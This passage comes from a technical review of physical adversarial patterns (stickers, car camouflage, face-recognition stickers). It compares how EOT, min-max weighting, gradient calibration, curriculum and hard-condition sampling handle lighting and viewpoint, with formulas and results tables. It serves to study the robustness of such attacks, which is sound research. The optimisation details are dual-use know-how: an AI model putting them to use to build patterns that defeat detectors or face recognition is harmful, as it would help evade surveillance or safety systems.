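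A distribution can also be too wide even when the designer accepts any amount of visible change. The grey sticker from the earlier toy example fools its classifier when the camera stores a value between about 0.21 and 0.59. The upper limit is 2.7 times the lower one, so no single sticker can work across gains that vary by more than that factor. The range for the printed turtle, 0.5 to 2.0, spans a factor of 4. EOT with uniform draws from that range gives a sticker value of 0.29, which succeeds in 83% of draws and fails whenever the gain is below 0.75. The value with the best worst case, 0.32, fails at both ends of the range. A real pattern has many pixels and more room to compromise, but nothing in the optimisation shows that the range was too wide.

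The shape of the distribution matters as well as its limits. If the designer draws the gain uniformly between 0.5 and 2.0, only 7% of views have a gain below 0.6. Drawing the logarithm of the gain uniformly, which makes halving and doubling the pixel values equally likely, raises that share to 13%. Combinations of extremes are rarer. With uniform draws over the turtle's ranges, about 1% of views combine a gain below 0.6 with an offset below −0.10, so a batch of 40 independent views includes such a view in roughly one step out of three.

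Designers also vary some transformations over much wider ranges than others. Cools and colleagues let the size of the patch vary fivefold, from 25% to 125%, but keep contrast between 0.8 and 1.2. That may be sensible, since size varies a great deal with distance, but it makes "robust under EOT" much stronger evidence of robustness to size than to lighting. Widening the photometric range does not always help, as the colour jitter on REAP's signs showed.

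### Between the average and the worst case

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, treat EOT over K types of transformation as the special case in which every type has the weight 1/K. Their method adjusts the weights during the attack. It looks for the pattern δ that minimises, against the most damaging weights w,

Σ w_i × F_i(δ) − (γ/2) × ‖w − 1/K‖²

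where the weights add up to 1. The last term penalises weights that stray from equality. A very large γ gives the ordinary average, and a γ near zero puts all the weight on the worst condition, which makes the optimisation unstable. With two conditions, the weight of the first is

w₁ = 1/2 + (F₁ − F₂) / (2γ)

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 10, the value they used for transformations, a condition whose loss is 4 higher than the other's gets a weight of 0.7. The software alternates between one step on the pattern and one step on the weights.

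The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with six fixed versions of each image. The table gives the accuracy of LeNet, one of the four networks, on the attacked images, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Version of the image | Equal weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.7% | 8.5% |
| Brightness changed | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| Gamma of 1.3 | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| Mirrored | 21.9% | 14.8% |
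| Upside down | 15.5% | 13.9% |
| Cropped | 15.4% | 13.4% |

The share of images that fooled the network in all six versions rose from 56.5% to 63.6%, while the average over versions rose only from 87.3% to 88.6%. On the other three networks, the all-versions rate rose by 4 to 6 points. The photometric changes were barely harder than no change, so the method made the attack slightly weaker under them and stronger on mirrored images. A worst-case objective gives weight to lighting only if the simulated lighting is difficult.

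The success rates may include images that LeNet would have misclassified without an attack, since it labelled only 65% of unaltered test images correctly. In a separate comparison, the relative improvement was 8.2% for fixed transformations but only 4.3% for random ones, which are closer to real camera conditions.

### When conditions disagree

EOT's gradient estimate is noisiest where the gradients from the sampled views disagree. In the toy example, the slopes at v = 0.20 are 8 for noon and 6 for dusk. Both raise the value, so even a single draw moves it in the right direction. At the compromise of 0.48, where the two slopes cancel, the average slope over 10 draws is typically off by about 1.0, and over 40 draws by about 0.5.

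*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* measured how much this noise can matter. On a ten-class set of photographs, the standard EOT attack lowered a randomised defence's accuracy only from 89% to 71%, while an improved attack lowered it to 6%. The tested variants with less noisy gradients were generally stronger attacks. Combining several momentum terms, which reuse gradients from earlier steps, lowered accuracy to 23% on its own.

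These were digital attacks on a defence that averages its predictions over random copies of the image, so their numbers don't apply to printed patterns. But they show that a failed EOT run is weak evidence that no working pattern exists. Sayles and colleagues could not get their LED attack to converge over widely varying room light, perhaps because the range was too wide or because the optimiser was too weak.

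*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that gradients from different viewpoints can cancel when a vehicle's camouflage has to work from all sides. The method sorts the views in a batch by loss, keeps the hardest view's gradient unchanged, and removes from each later gradient its component along the earlier ones, whether that component agrees or conflicts with them. For example, if the hardest view gives the gradient (2, 0) for two pixels and an easier view gives (−1, 1), the plain average is (0.5, 0.5). Removing the conflicting part of the second gradient leaves (0, 1), and the average becomes (1, 0.5), which moves twice as far in the direction the hardest view needs.

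Applied to the one-value sticker, the method would remove the easier light's gradient and move the sticker to 0.53, the best worst-case value. It therefore implicitly changes the objective as well as smoothing the optimisation.

On its own, this step lowered the average precision (AP) of YOLOv3 on the camouflaged car from 11.75% to 8.63%, and that of Faster R-CNN from 40.95% to 31.63%, while adding less than 5% to computing time. A second component, which spreads each gradient to neighbouring points of the texture, lowered YOLOv3's AP to 3.45% by itself. The study examined conflicts between viewpoints, and nobody in this literature seems to have measured how often gradients from different lights conflict.

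### Easy conditions first

PadvFace, the forehead sticker of Zheng and colleagues, instead starts by giving the easy conditions more weight. They argue that fitting a sticker to every condition at once makes the search harder and can lead to a poor solution. Singh and colleagues introduced their brightness curriculum for a similar reason, but it widens the range of gains instead of reweighting the views.

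Each simulated view i has a loss L_i and a weight p_i between 0 and 1. Besides a penalty that keeps the sticker smooth, the objective is the average over all views of

p_i × L_i + λ × (p_i²/2 − p_i)

The first term favours small weights, and the second favours weights near 1. For a fixed sticker, the slope with respect to p_i is L_i + λ(p_i − 1), and setting it to zero gives

p_i = 1 − L_i/λ

A view with a higher loss gets a smaller weight. If its loss exceeds λ, the formula gives a negative value, so the weight is set to 0 and the view is excluded. Raising λ above that loss includes it again. The software alternates between updating the weights and updating the sticker.

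Zheng and colleagues train in three stages and set λ at the start of each so that the average weight is 0.5 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 1.0 in the third. For a sticker meant to stop recognition, the loss is (1 + similarity)/2. The table shows two views with similarities of 0.2 and 0.5, which give losses of 0.60 and 0.75. For simplicity, it assumes that these values stay the same from stage to stage.

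| Stage | Steps | λ | Weight of easier view | Weight of harder view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.35 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3.4 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3,000 | unlimited | 1 | 1 |

The average weight can be 1.0 only if every weight is 1, so the last stage is in effect plain EOT. The curriculum can help only by giving that stage a better starting point. In this example, even the first stage differs only mildly from EOT, weighting the easier view 1.25 times as much as the harder one.

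The direct comparison with EOT consists of two training curves for one person, where each point is the average loss over 400 random simulated transformations. The curriculum's loss fell more slowly at first but ended lower. No physical test compares the two optimisers in a single session with everything else held equal.

Two of the paper's tests can be compared indirectly, because both used the same three volunteers with a neutral expression under normal light. The stickers made with plain EOT and the colour module reduced similarity to 0.22, 0.32 and 0.16. The stickers made with the curriculum, which otherwise modelled the same variations, reduced it to 0.27, 0.33 and 0.20. Plain EOT did slightly better for all three people, but the difference is smaller than the unexplained variation between the paper's sets of measurements. The comparison therefore doesn't show that plain EOT is better,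 but it doesn't support the curriculum either.

The earlier tests at three light levels compare two versions that both use the curriculum. The full version adds random contrast of 0.5 to 1.1, a random brightness shift of 0.05 to 0.10, and photographs of four facial expressions. The table gives each person's average similarity across the three levels for stickers meant to stop recognition.

| Person | No sticker | Without added variations | With added variations |
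|---|---|---|---|
| 04 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 07 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 09 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Stickers meant to impersonate someone else improved too, with average similarity to the victim rising by 0.03 to 0.07. The gain could still come from the added expressions rather than the added lighting. The full version kept much the same lead when the light stayed normal and only the expression changed, for example 0.48 against 0.53 for person 09. Making four stickers per person, one with neither variation, one with lighting only, one with expressions only and one with both, would separate the causes.

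### Hard conditions more often

Lou and colleagues mapped where three earlier EOT-based camouflages failed and found similar angles each time, which they attribute to the car's shape and its unpainted parts. They argue that easy conditions are the problem because gradients from easy views outweigh those from hard ones early in optimization, and the pattern settles too soon.

R-PGA divides the camera positions and lights into q bins and keeps a difficulty score s_i for each. Every score starts at 10, so the optimiser visits all the bins early. After each visit, the new score is half the old score plus half the current loss. R-PGA then draws bin i with probability proportional to exp(s_i/τ), where τ = 1.

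They prove that this sampling follows the gradient of a smooth stand-in for the worst case:

τ × log Σ exp(L_i/τ)

The proof applies only approximately, because it requires the scores to match the current losses, and the table holds running averages instead. The stand-in is also loose, since it can exceed the largest loss by up to τ × log q, which is 6.9 for 1,000 bins. If each loss is a single detection confidence between 0 and 1, the hardest bin is sampled at most e (about 2.7) times as often as the easiest once the scores have settled. This moderate shift away from the average does not support the paper's claim of guaranteed uniform robustness.

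Sampling hard bins more often still improved the attack, lowering AP from 0.065 to 0.023 on YOLOv3 and from 0.288 to 0.252 on PVT, the most resistant of the six detectors. These are averages over all conditions, and the paper doesn't give results for the worst condition with and without this sampling. Its plots of the loss across angles average over weather and distance, so a failure in one kind of light would not show up in them.

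The method aimed at hard conditions also improved the average. No pattern can beat the true optimum of the average objective on that same average, so the EOT run in the comparison either stopped short of its optimum or was tested under conditions that differed from its training. The same reasoning applies to the small rise in the average that Wang and colleagues found. Some of the benefit credited to worst-case objectives may therefore come from better optimisation.

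Wei and colleagues' search for damaging camera settings produced the largest gain in photographs. The photographic evidence on lighting is thin, since R-PGA was no steadier than ACTIVE across light levels on the model car.

### Conditions that no weight can reach

These methods all redistribute weight among simulated conditions. If the simulation never includes a hard shadow, that condition has no loss F_i, so no choice of weights can make the pattern withstand it.

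The camouflage of Liang and colleagues seems to be a case of this. Their equations take the car's colours directly from the texture and paste the car onto a simulated background, with no term for light falling on the paint. In the CARLA driving simulator, the camouflage still worked in every kind of weather, with an AP of 1.9% at night and 5.3% at noon, its worst result, which they attribute to overexposure. Lou and colleagues tested this method on a model car under the name GCAC. It did far worse in low light than in normal light, and it also did badly in strong light, where the AP was 64%. Three of GCAC's designers also worked on the later paper, so the poor results are unlikely to come from a team's unfamiliarity with the method. The car model, the printing and the distances also differed, but none of those explains why the result depended so heavily on the light.

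Adaptive weighting can make such an omission worse because it measures difficulty by the simulated loss. For example, tests with digitally pasted patches greatly overstate real success in the close, slanted views that Yuan and Zhang checked. An optimiser that samples hard conditions more often would treat those views as fairly easy and sample them less. The same would happen with any lighting in which the simulation overstates the attack's success, and only photographs taken in that lighting would reveal the error.
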